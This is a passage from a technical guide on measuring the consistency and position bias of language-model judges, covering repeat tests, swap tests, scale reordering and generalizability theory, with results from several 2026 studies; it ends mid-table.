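But a low alpha can also come from a set of items that hardly differ. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three people rated 209 recordings of conversations with a voice agent on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, and the alpha between the raters was close to zero or negative for all eight qualities. For speech clarity, alpha was −0.15, yet an AI judge's score was within one point of the raters' average for 91 percent of the recordings.

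The researchers attribute the low alphas to the bunching of the ratings, which is only part of the explanation. The raters also differed considerably in strictness, with one averaging 3.74 for speech clarity and another 4.85. The comparison was between people, but bunching affects alpha in the same way when one judge repeats its own ratings. Reports of alpha should therefore include the raw agreement and the number of times the judge gave each verdict.

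For numerical scores, a common measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. In its simplest form it is

$\text{ICC} = \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance of repeated scores for the same item. Yagubyan had two judges score each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, and found ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77. These look poor, but the responses were nearly all good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 for the two sets. Repeated scores for one response had a variance of about 0.36, not much less than the 0.44 between questions. If the responses had ranged more widely, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same run-to-run variance would have given an ICC of 0.92.

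An ICC therefore depends on the items as well as the judge, and it does not show how far a score typically moves from run to run. In Yagubyan's test, the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, two single scores must differ by about 1.7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The average gap between competing responses was much smaller, at 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

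### Close comparisons

Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good responses to stress-test the judges. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are small OpenAI models that were old by 2026. At a temperature of 1, both had average flip rates of nearly 14 percent, but the medians were only 4 and 6 percent. Each judge had eight questions with flip rates above 20 percent. One judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on eight questions, and the other did so on ten.

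Flip rates were highest for coding, writing and reasoning, and below 5 percent for factual knowledge and role-play. Each category had only two to four questions, so these differences are weak evidence about the categories themselves. For example, on the two ethics questions, one judge averaged a flip rate of zero and the other averaged 27 percent.

Because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, these flip rates reflect both position bias and random sampling. A judge that always chose the first response would give the same verdict every time on identical requests, but its flip rate in this test would be close to 50 percent.

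The same doubt applies to the temperature test. With the temperature at zero and ten runs per question, the average flip rate fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the computers that run the models. But GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50 percent on one question, and a completely repeatable judge with a strong position bias could produce that rate if the order still varied. Using ten runs instead of 50 would also have lowered the measured rates slightly.

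Yagubyan also tested a second prompt on ten questions, running each judge 20 times per question with each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. This probably overstates the effect of wording, because the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions. And when a judge is almost evenly split on a question, two sets of 20 runs can easily produce different majorities even with the same prompt.

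### Clear questions and vague ones

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on several kinds of judgment, at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the judges decided whether each of about 5,200 summaries was factually consistent with its source. In another, they compared 761 pairs of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, choosing the better conversation in each pair or declaring a tie. The table gives each judge's alpha across its own three runs.

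| Judge | Factual consistency of a summary | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All three judges were less consistent when choosing between conversations. That task is more subjective, since a judge has to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity against each other. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because for the conversations the researchers counted a change from a win to a tie as a smaller disagreement than a change from one winner to the other. But even the most consistent judge, Qwen3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 percent of the pairs.

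Adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. For the summaries, no judge's alpha moved by more than about 0.02. Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned sampling off and found slightly lower agreement with human labels, which they describe as a trade-off between self-agreement and performance. The evidence for this trade-off is thin, because the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same judge. Taking the majority verdict of three runs had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

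A judge's consistency also depends on the criterion, even within a single task. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had high alphas for coherence and factual consistency but very low ones for fluency. Fluency may be harder to define, but if nearly all the summaries were fluent, the low alphas could also come from ratings bunched close together.

Lau found a similar pattern with answers from a company's chatbot. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored each answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at each of two temperatures. Completeness was generally the least stable. The prompt did not list what a full answer should contain, so the judge had to decide. In one answer, the chatbot said it could not supply a requested diagram. Gemini gave the answer 1 for completeness because it fully explained the limitation, while a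 GPT model gave it 0.5 because it suggested no alternatives. If both readings are plausible to a judge, it could switch between them from run to run.

Lau's results also show that an average can hide serious inconsistency. At a temperature of 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low average spread because it gave most answers the same accuracy score every time, but it alternated between 0 and 1 on a few answers, which made those scores useless. Lowering the temperature to 0 almost eliminated its variation but helped the two Anthropic models little, and Claude Haiku 4.5 became less consistent on completeness. Lau presents the spreads as charts and does not say how many answers the models scored, so these results are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

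### Single criteria and whole submissions

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests AI agents on carrying out research that a scientist has proposed and writing it up as a paper. Judges grade each submission against a long list of specific criteria, some about the research itself and others about integrity, such as whether the reported numbers match the logs. A submission passes a stage only if it meets every criterion in that stage.

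To choose a judge for *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times. The table shows how often all four runs matched.

| What has to match in all four runs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on one research criterion | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Rating on one integrity criterion | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Pass or fail on integrity as a whole | 86.5% | 69.2% |
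| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was steadier on single criteria but much less steady on whole submissions. This can happen because failing one criterion fails the whole stage. If a submission contains invented results and a judge fails it for that on every run, the judge's ratings on five other criteria can change between runs without affecting the outcome. But if a submission clearly meets every criterion except one, which is borderline, the whole submission switches between pass and fail each time the rating on that criterion changes.

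A judge can therefore change many ratings but few outcomes, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues infer that more of Claude Opus 5.5's changes fell on criteria that decided the outcome, while more of GPT-6 Astra's fell on submissions that were failing anyway. This inference fits the numbers well, but they did not report a count of where the changes fell.

Strictness complicates the comparison, because a judge that fails every submission always agrees with itself. On the combined test of integrity and completeness, GPT-6 Astra's four runs agreed on every submission only because they failed all 52. The researchers acknowledge this and give more weight to the integrity stage and the overall grade, where verdicts varied. They chose GPT-6 Astra as the benchmark's judge and combined four runs by majority vote. That suits their purpose, because the main result is the share of submissions that pass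 every stage. Claude Opus 5.5's steadier ratings might have been more useful for telling the agents which criteria to work on.

### Where judges are highly consistent

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) gave a judge a much narrower task. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are short lists of facts, such as the awards a film won. A program pairs each item in a model's list with the closest item in a reference list, and the judge decides only whether each pair matches. The resulting score, from 0 to 1, reflects both missing and invented items.

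In one experiment, the open model GPT-OSS-120B graded each answer from three Claude models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86 and 90 percent of the answers received the same score all five times. Each model's average score barely changed, varying by at most 0.0017 across the five runs, because random increases and decreases in individual scores nearly cancelled out over thousands of answers. Someone comparing models could therefore safely ignore this variation, but it matters when relying on the score of a single answer.

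The reference lists probably explain much of this stability, since comparing two names leaves little room for interpretation. The difficulty of the questions also helped. In the benchmark's main results, about 39 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's answers scored zero, and many were probably so clearly wrong that no run was likely to mark any part correct.

Sunkavalli's preregistered audit of essay scoring found that judges gave stable scores without reference answers. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Each essay received five scores, in steps of 40 points, for a total between 0 and 1,000. Differences between runs accounted for 7.8 percent of the variance in the totals. Nine judges reached 0.80 on a measure similar to the ICC with a single run, and the other three needed two.

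Several features of the test favoured stability. The judges returned only scores, without reasoning first, so runs had less text in which to diverge. The essays also ranged widely in quality. Even so, setting the temperature to zero removed 38 to 100 percent of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge.

The scores were stable but not accurate. Their correlations with human scores were only 0.47 to 0.56. One judge's average was 30 points above the human average, while another's was 189 points below it.

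The width of the scale also affects how consistent the essay judges appear. The run-to-run variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43 points, slightly more than one step on one of the five scores. This hardly affects the ranking of essays whose totals differ by hundreds of points. But two runs will often give the same essay different totals, so a test that required exact matches would have made these judges look unreliable. Reducing the totals to pass or fail would remove most of these differences, except for essays near the pass mark.

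Studies that report the share of items on which all runs gave the same verdict can be roughly compared by estimating how often pairs of runs disagree. If one run out of four differs from the rest, three of the six possible pairs disagree. Any other split produces more disagreeing pairs, so at least half the pairs disagree on any item where the four verdicts are not all the same.

| Judge and task | Runs | Items with all verdicts equal | Pairs of runs that differ, at least |
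|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, better conversation (Haldar and Hockenmaier) | 3 | 61.3% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, overall grade (Lee and colleagues) | 4 | 57.7% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, overall grade (Lee and colleagues) | 4 | 86.5% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, list scores (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran) | 5 | 86–90% | 4–5% |

Qwen3 has the highest minimum on this scale because it had only three runs in which to differ, even though it gave unanimous verdicts more often than Claude Opus 5.5. The table is not a ranking of the models, because only the two that graded research submissions did the same task. An overseer choosing a judge would have to run the candidates on the same items.

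### How people compare

In essay marking, physiotherapy and clinical diagnosis, researchers routinely have the same person assess the same case twice. The benchmarks that Haldar and Hockenmaier used include at most ratings by different people, which measure how much people disagree with each other rather than with themselves.

On MT-Bench, the alpha between human raters was 0.48, while the alpha between repeated judgments by the same model was 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3. Different standards lower the agreement between two people but not a judge's agreement with itself, so these figures don't show that the models are more consistent than people. For the same reason, experts' agreement with each other on summaries, which ranged from 0.40 for relevance to 0.80 for factual consistency, is of little use for estimating how often one expert would change a rating.

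Yagubyan makes a similar comparison between the judges' 86 percent consistency and the 81 percent agreement between human raters on MT-Bench. The 86 percent is the share of runs that match the most common verdict. The chance that two runs agree is lower, at roughly 79 percent. It would be fairer to compare agreement between two people with agreement between two judges. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 76 percent of the questions, though these were different questions from the ones the human raters judged.

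Sayyad and colleagues argue that an automated judge is bound to be more consistent than people because it does not get tired or change mood. They may well be right, but they did not test this by having the judge score the same recordings repeatedly, and sampling at the temperature of 1 they used adds its own variation. A direct test would have people and a judge rate the same items twice. People would need a long gap between rounds because they might remember their first answers. The judge would not need a gap if each rating were a separate request, since it would have no record of its earlier verdict.

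## Testing whether order and wording change the verdict

A repeat test cannot catch a judge that always prefers whichever response comes first, because it gives the same verdict every time. To find such faults, an overseer changes something that should not matter, such as the order of the responses, and checks whether the verdict changes.

### The swap test

A swap test checks one pair of responses, X and Y, in four steps:

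1. Send the judge the pair with X first and Y second, and record the verdict.
2. Send a separate request with the positions exchanged and everything else the same.
3. Translate both verdicts from positions into responses. "The first is better" means X in the first request and Y in the second.
4. Compare the translated verdicts.

A program that skips the third step will count a judge that always picks the first response as perfectly consistent.

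| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | Second is better | X wins twice: consistent |
| Second is better | First is better | Y wins twice: consistent |
| First is better | First is better | The first position wins twice: contradiction |
| Second is better | Second is better | The second position wins twice: contradiction |
| Tie in one order | A winner in the other | Partial disagreement |
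| Tie | Tie | Consistent, but no winner |

The test needs no answer key. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that swapping the order of two summaries cannot change which one is better, so if the two verdicts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a judge that picked at random would choose the same response in both orders half the time, and one that called every pair a tie would never fail.

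### Separating a lean from chance

If the verdict on a pair changes when the order is swapped, the cause may be position bias or the run-to-run variation that a repeat test measures. To tell them apart, the overseer repeats each order several times. Suppose X wins nine of ten runs when it comes first and four of ten when it comes second. The judge seems to favor the first position, but ten runs per order are barely enough to show this, since a gap this wide would appear about 6 percent of the time even if order made no difference.

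Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, a statistical method for combining conflicting verdicts, show how the two orders separate the judge's preference from its lean. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Leaving out a constant factor, their model is

$\text{log-odds that X wins} = \begin{cases} q + b & \text{if X comes first} \\ q - b & \text{if X comes second} \end{cases}$

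where $q$ is the judge's preference for X and $b$ is its lean towards the first position. The average of the two log-odds gives $q$, and half their difference gives $b$. If the true rates in the example are 90 and 40 percent, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, so $q$ is 0.90 and $b$ is 1.30. Without the lean, X would win 71 percent of the time. With two equally good responses, the lean alone would make the first one win 79 percent of the time.

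For a whole set of pairs, the overseer can more simply compare how often two runs disagree when the order stays the same with how often they disagree when it changes. In the example, these rates are 33 and 58 percent. The 25-point difference equals the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.4. If order had no effect, the difference would be zero.

Zarei and colleagues collected the data for this comparison. Their judges read pairs of news article summaries and had to pick a winner from each pair. For 50 of the articles, the researchers ran every pair three times in each order, at temperature zero where the judge supported it.

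| Judge | Verdicts that differ, same order | Pairs with contradictory verdicts after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's contradictions come from presentation order, while chance explains roughly two-thirds of GPT-OSS-120b's. A swap test without repeats would not have shown this difference. Running GPT-4o-mini again in the same order would therefore do almost nothing to reduce its contradictions.

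### Fixed and random orders

Many comparisons have a natural order, such as the old model's answer first and the new model's second, but always using that order hides position bias. In the example, if a pipeline always put X first, X would win 90 percent of the time and two runs would agree 82 percent of the time, so the result would look clear and stable. If the pipeline always put X second, Y would win 60 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that verdicts from a single order, however many are collected, reveal only the sum of preference and lean.

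Choosing the order at random for each run, as Yagubyan did, removes this distortion from the average but makes the individual verdicts look noisy. X would win 65 percent of the time, and two runs would agree only 54.5 percent of the time. Someone who saw only these verdicts might conclude that the judge samples too randomly and lower its temperature, which would not remove the lean. Recording the order with every verdict lets the overseer split the results by order and avoid this confusion.

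### How large the effect is

For their main experiment, Zarei and colleagues had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary had won 74 percent of the comparisons, so they made the models revise until nearly every summary was within 10 percent of a target length, which cut the figure to 57 percent. Each judge then compared all six pairs of summaries for each article in both orders. They used two prompt layouts, one with the article before the summaries and one with it after them.

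Contradictions ranged from 24 percent of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. If they were random, the first position would win both times about as often as the second, but the split was usually uneven.

| Judge | Article first: first position wins twice | Article first: second position wins twice | Article last: first position wins twice | Article last: second position wins twice |
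|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Moving the article reversed the lean for three of the four judges. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. It would therefore be misleading to say that DeepSeek-V3.1 prefers the first response.

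This pattern may not hold for other judges. Zhang and colleagues also tested summaries, placing the article first, and all three of their judges favoured the second summary, which was farther from the article. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position twice on 794 pairs and the first position twice on one. For GPT-4o-mini, the counts were 273 and 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, at 68 and 38. According to their fitted model, when two summaries are equally good and the judge names a winner, Claude Haiku 4.5 picks the second 99 percent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55 percent.

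DeepSeek-V4-Flash did favor one position on other material. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had judges compare texts thousands of words long at temperature zero. When the order of two pieces of creative writing was swapped, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to pick the same piece on 62 percent of pairs, GPT-4o-mini on 79 percent and Kimi-K2.6 on 11 percent. Chance alone cannot push this rate above 50 percent, so the first two figures must reflect a preference for one position. An overseer should therefore run the swap test on the material the judge will evaluate.

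*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders and could declare ties. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, was inconsistent on 7 percent of the easy pairs and 25 percent of the hard ones. The abstract describes GPT-5 as similar on difficult cases, but the detailed results give GPT-5-Chat a rate of 44 percent.

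People were inconsistent on 14.5 percent of the easy pairs and 33 percent of the hard ones in a smaller sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and do not measure position bias. The models' figures combine position bias with chance, because each judge saw each order only once, at its default temperature.

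Most of these judges are old or small by the standards of late 2026. All those in SAGE date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o-mini, which appears in four of the studies, is a small model from 2024. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Swapping the order of the copies changed at least 24 percent of each judge's verdicts, and 31 percent on average. A high rate is not surprising because the copies were nearly identical, but it shows that order still affects the verdicts of newer models.

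| Study | Pairs | Judges | Inconsistent after a swap | Does a tie in one order count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of matched length | 4, old or small | 24–53% | No ties allowed |
| Feng and colleagues | Answers from different models | 13, from 2025 or earlier | 7–28% | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Answers from one model | The same 13 | 25–57% | Yes |
| Ai and colleagues | One answer, advertisement moved | 8 large models, most from 2026 | 24% at best, 31% on average | Yes |
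| Chen and colleagues | Long creative texts | 7 models of mixed age and size | 11–79% | No |

### Letting the judge say "equal"

If a judge falls back on position when it cannot tell two responses apart, allowing ties seems an obvious remedy. Ties also provide information that forced choices do not. Zhang and colleagues prove that when X wins 60 percent of forced choices, the results cannot distinguish a judge that prefers X 60 percent of the time from one that considers the pair a tie half the time, prefers X in 30 percent of cases and prefers Y in 20 percent.

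When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option and changed nothing else, order disagreement rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Contradictions usually became rarer, but many pairs now got a tie in one order and a winner in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, contradictions fell from 27 to 13 percent of pairs, while another 26 percent got a tie in only one order. This judge arguably improved, since a tie in one order is a milder fault than a contradiction. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the new option on only one pair in 1,200, yet its contradictions rose from 53 to 70 percent, apparently because the changed wording strengthened its bias towards the first position.

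The option worked better when combined with a step the researchers call reflection, in which the judge first writes a separate analysis of each summary without naming a winner. The judge then compares the two summaries on informativeness, factual consistency, coherence and fluency, using the same analyses in both orders. Compared with judging these criteria without the option or reflection, the combination reduced order disagreement by 44 to 65 percent in all eight settings.

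That baseline makes the result look better than it is, because judging by criterion had often increased disagreement. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini showed order disagreement on 28 percent of pairs when it only had to name the better summary, and on 36 percent with the full procedure. In the other seven settings, the full procedure produced less disagreement than the simple question.

Much of the improvement came from ties. With the full procedure, judges declared a tie in both orders on 51 to 67 percent of comparisons and named the same winner in both on only 9 to 29 percent. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, the two winners differed about half the time, so these preferences were little better than chance. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so they could not check whether the tied summaries were equally good. An overseer who allows ties should report how often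 the judge names the same winner in both orders, as well as how often it names different ones.

### Are flips on close pairs a fault?

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers read too much into these flip rates. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-probabilities of the two outcomes differ by exactly $|\Delta|$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two items' strengths. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, both outcomes are about equally likely, so changed verdicts are expected. If $|\Delta|$ is large, one outcome is much more likely, and a changed verdict is a real error. An ordinary flip rate gives every pair the same weight, so close pairs dominate it even though they matter least for a ranking.

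Brocai and Becker illustrate this with simulated judges, each of which agrees with people on exactly 60 percent of pairs. Judges whose errors fall on close pairs recover the human ranking well, and much better than judges whose errors fall on clearly different pairs.

They then tested six small judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and on 200 graded student essays. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows the results for three of the judges on the school texts. "Close" and "far" refer to the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in the human ranking.

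| Judge | Same winner twice, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma-3-4B contradicted itself on more than three-quarters of the pairs but ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Across both collections, consistency on far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking quality. Consistency on all pairs had a correlation of 0.56, which is not statistically significant with only 12 data points. The SAGE results also fit the argument, since every judge was much less consistent when the answers came from one model.

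Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs of summaries on which their judges contradicted themselves were almost exactly as similar as the other pairs. This is weak evidence against the idea that judges contradict themselves more often when two summaries are close in quality, because the study measured similarity of wording and meaning, and two similar summaries can still differ in quality. All the pairs were also quite similar.

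The argument gives an overseer good reason not to reject a judge for a high flip rate alone, provided the goal is a ranking, each item takes part in many comparisons, and the judge sees both orders. It does not show that the flips are those of a well-calibrated judge, which under the Bradley–Terry model would flip at random and favour each position equally often. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it chose the first position 97 percent of the time on the school texts and the second position 97 percent of the time on the essays. A pipeline with a fixed order would push nearly all of these close calls toward the same position within each set of texts. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their results do not make position bias harmless.

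The argument also doesn't help when the close calls matter. A single borderline comparison can decide the outcome of a gate, and someone choosing between two strong models will mostly have close pairs to compare. Flips on far pairs are errors in any use, and GPT-5.4-nano contradicted itself on one in ten of those pairs. Reporting consistency separately for close and far pairs would therefore be more informative. That requires estimating the gap within each pair from human ratings or another source independent of the judge, because a judge's own scores could hide its mistakes.

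### Changing the wording

Likewise, if two instructions ask for the same thing, the verdict should not depend on which one the judge receives. In practice, it is hard to change the wording without changing the task, a problem that also affected Yagubyan's prompt test.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, avoided most of this problem by making only trivial edits. They put typing errors in five important words, added three line breaks, or replaced verbs and adjectives with synonyms. In their view, larger changes, such as reordering the marking criteria, create a new instrument that needs its own test.

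Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. Choi and colleagues use it to separate the quality of a response from the effect of the wording. For wording $p$ and response $j$, the chance of a score of at least $k$ is

$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$

Here $\theta_j$ is the estimated quality of the response, which is the same for every wording. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality above which the judge is more likely than not to give a score of at least $k$, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply its scores respond to quality. A wording that makes the judge stricter raises the thresholds, while one that makes its scores less sensitive to quality lowers $\alpha_p$. The estimate $\theta_j$ reflects what the judge treats as quality, so it can include systematic error.

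The researchers summarize consistency by measuring how widely $\theta$ varies among responses that received the same score, and how much this spread changes between wordings. They accept a judge if the standard deviation of the spread across wordings is less than 10 percent of its mean. A wording that made the judge uniformly stricter might barely affect this measure, so an overseer with a fixed pass mark should look at the thresholds too.

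*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of which were old by 2026. According to the paper's ICML 2026 summary, no judge was reliable in every setting, and some were sensitive to exact wording. More detailed instructions made those judges more consistent. The researchers treated temperature zero as deterministic, so some of the variation they attribute to wording could be ordinary run-to-run variation.

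In the summary experiment, Zarei and colleagues compared the verdicts from prompts with and without the "equal" option, with the article last in both and ties left out. For GPT-4o-mini, 24 percent of the verdicts differed between the two prompts, against about 2 percent when the prompt stayed the same, so the wording clearly had an effect. For GPT-OSS-120b, 17 percent differed between the prompts and 12 to 15 percent differed when the prompt stayed the same, so most of the apparent effect was chance.

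### Reordering the scale and swapping the labels

A judge that scores one response at a time can also have a position bias. Its instructions often list the possible scores with a description of each, and it may favor scores in certain positions on that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models by reordering such lists. For a five-point scale, they used ten orders in which each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that ignored position would choose each position 20 percent of the time, whatever scores the responses deserved.

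When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option listed 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 28 percent of the time and the last 17 percent. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20 percent of the time. The bias persisted with scales of two, three and nine points, so it can also affect pass-or-fail questions. For five of the six judges, it was weakest on the three- or five-point scale.

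These shifts can change decisions. When a prompt had several responses, changing only the order of the scale changed which one was rated highest on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. When a judge scored several criteria in one request, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. Averaging scores over different orders of the scale brought them closer to human ratings, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten orders gave, and five gave about 85 percent.

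Exchanging the meanings of the labels is the equivalent of a swap test for a monitor that answers A or B. One prompt tells the judge to answer A if the agent stayed within its task and B if it did not, and the other reverses this. Suppose the log-file transcript passes in 70 percent of runs when A means "pass" and in 40 percent when B does. The judge is biased towards the letter A, and a pipeline that used only the first prompt would pass more borderline transcripts than one that used only the second.

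Exchanging the letters is a cleaner test than reversing the question. A judge that tends to answer "yes" will contradict itself when asked both "Did the agent exceed its task?" and "Did the agent stay within its task?", and a judge that reads "exceed" as implying serious harm may do so too. None of the studies described above measured either effect, so an overseer would have to run the test on the monitor in question.

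### What averaging over both orders removes

Averaging over both orders removes a lean that is equally strong in each. In the example with X and Y, X wins 90 percent of the time in one order and 40 percent in the other. The average, 65 percent, is on the same side of 50 as the 71 percent that X would get without the lean. Under the model of Zhang and colleagues, the average is always on the same side of 50 as the result without the lean. Some of the bias can remain if the lean depends on the responses, for example because the judge overlooks the end of a long text only when that text comes second.

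Even with averaging, one run in each order is unreliable. X wins both runs 36 percent of the time and Y wins both 6 percent. In the remaining 58 percent, the verdicts contradict each other and there is no winner. More runs in each order would reduce this random error, but adding runs in only one order would bring back the position bias.

Swapping the two answers also leaves any preference for their content in place, because the content moves with the answer. In the advertising study, people gave the end of the answer a placement score of 0.36 when the advertisement was labelled as sponsored, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.85. A score of 0.25 would mean no preference among the four positions. This preference is for where the advertisement sits within an answer, so swapping the two answers doesn't correct it.

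The summary judges also had preferences that remained when both orders were counted. GPT-4o-mini gave one model's summaries a win rate 13 to 16 points above the average of the other judges, while GPT-OSS-120b gave the same model a win rate 10 to 15 points below the average of the other judges.

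## Finding which source of variation matters most

An overseer who can make only nine calls per transcript can decide whether to use them on more runs, more wordings or more judges by running a small pilot that varies all three, then estimating how much of the variance in the scores comes from each. Repeat tests and swap tests don't provide this comparison, because a repeat test varies only the run and a swap test varies only the order. The usual way to divide up the variance is generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests that people mark. It treats the wording, the judge and the run as samples from a larger set of acceptable choices, and estimates how much a score would change with a different sample.

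### A pilot that crosses every source

Suppose the overseer has three judge models score 100 transcripts under three wordings of the instructions, and runs every combination twice. This takes 100 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,800 calls. The design is called crossed because every judge scores every transcript under every wording.

The two runs of each combination differ only by chance, so the spread between them gives the run-to-run variance. To isolate the judges' effect, the overseer averages each judge's scores for each transcript over wordings and runs. Judges will disagree partly because some score everything lower than others do. Subtracting each judge's average score removes this difference in severity. If one judge still rates the log-file transcript above another transcript and a second judge ranks them the other way round, that disagreement is part of the item-by-judge component. The item-by-wording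 component comes from the same calculation with judges and wordings swapped. The differences between transcripts that persist across all wordings and judges form the item component, which is the signal.

These averages still contain some chance variation. If the run-to-run variance is 0.10, a judge's average over six runs of a transcript has a chance variance of 0.10/6, or about 0.017. Statistical software subtracts this chance variance before attributing the rest to judges or wordings.

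Running each combination of judge, transcript and wording a second time also helps separate chance from a judge's consistent reaction to one transcript under one wording. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, makes the general point that such a reaction can't be told apart from chance when there is only one result per combination.

### Where extra calls help

When the aim is to rank items, reliability is the share of the variance in the averaged scores that comes from the items themselves:

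$\text{reliability} = \dfrac{\sigma^2_{i}}{\sigma^2_{i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{iw}}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ij}}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_w n_j n_r}}$

The four components are items ($\sigma^2_i$), item-by-wording ($\sigma^2_{iw}$), item-by-judge ($\sigma^2_{ij}$) and run-to-run ($\sigma^2_r$). The average covers $n_w$ wordings, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs of each combination. The formula divides the item-by-wording component by $n_w$, the item-by-judge component by $n_j$, and the run-to-run component by the total number of runs, $n_w n_j n_r$. An extra run of each combination therefore shrinks only the run-to-run term, while an extra judge shrinks both the run-to-run and item-by-judge terms. The intraclass correlation is the same kind of ratio with run-to-run variation as its only error.

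As an invented example, suppose the pilot gives 0.50 for items, 0.10 for item-by-wording, 0.20 for item-by-judge and 0.10 for run-to-run variation. The example ignores variation that depends on the item, wording and judge together.

| Wordings × judges × runs | Calls per item | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 1 × 1 × 10 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 × 1 × 1 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
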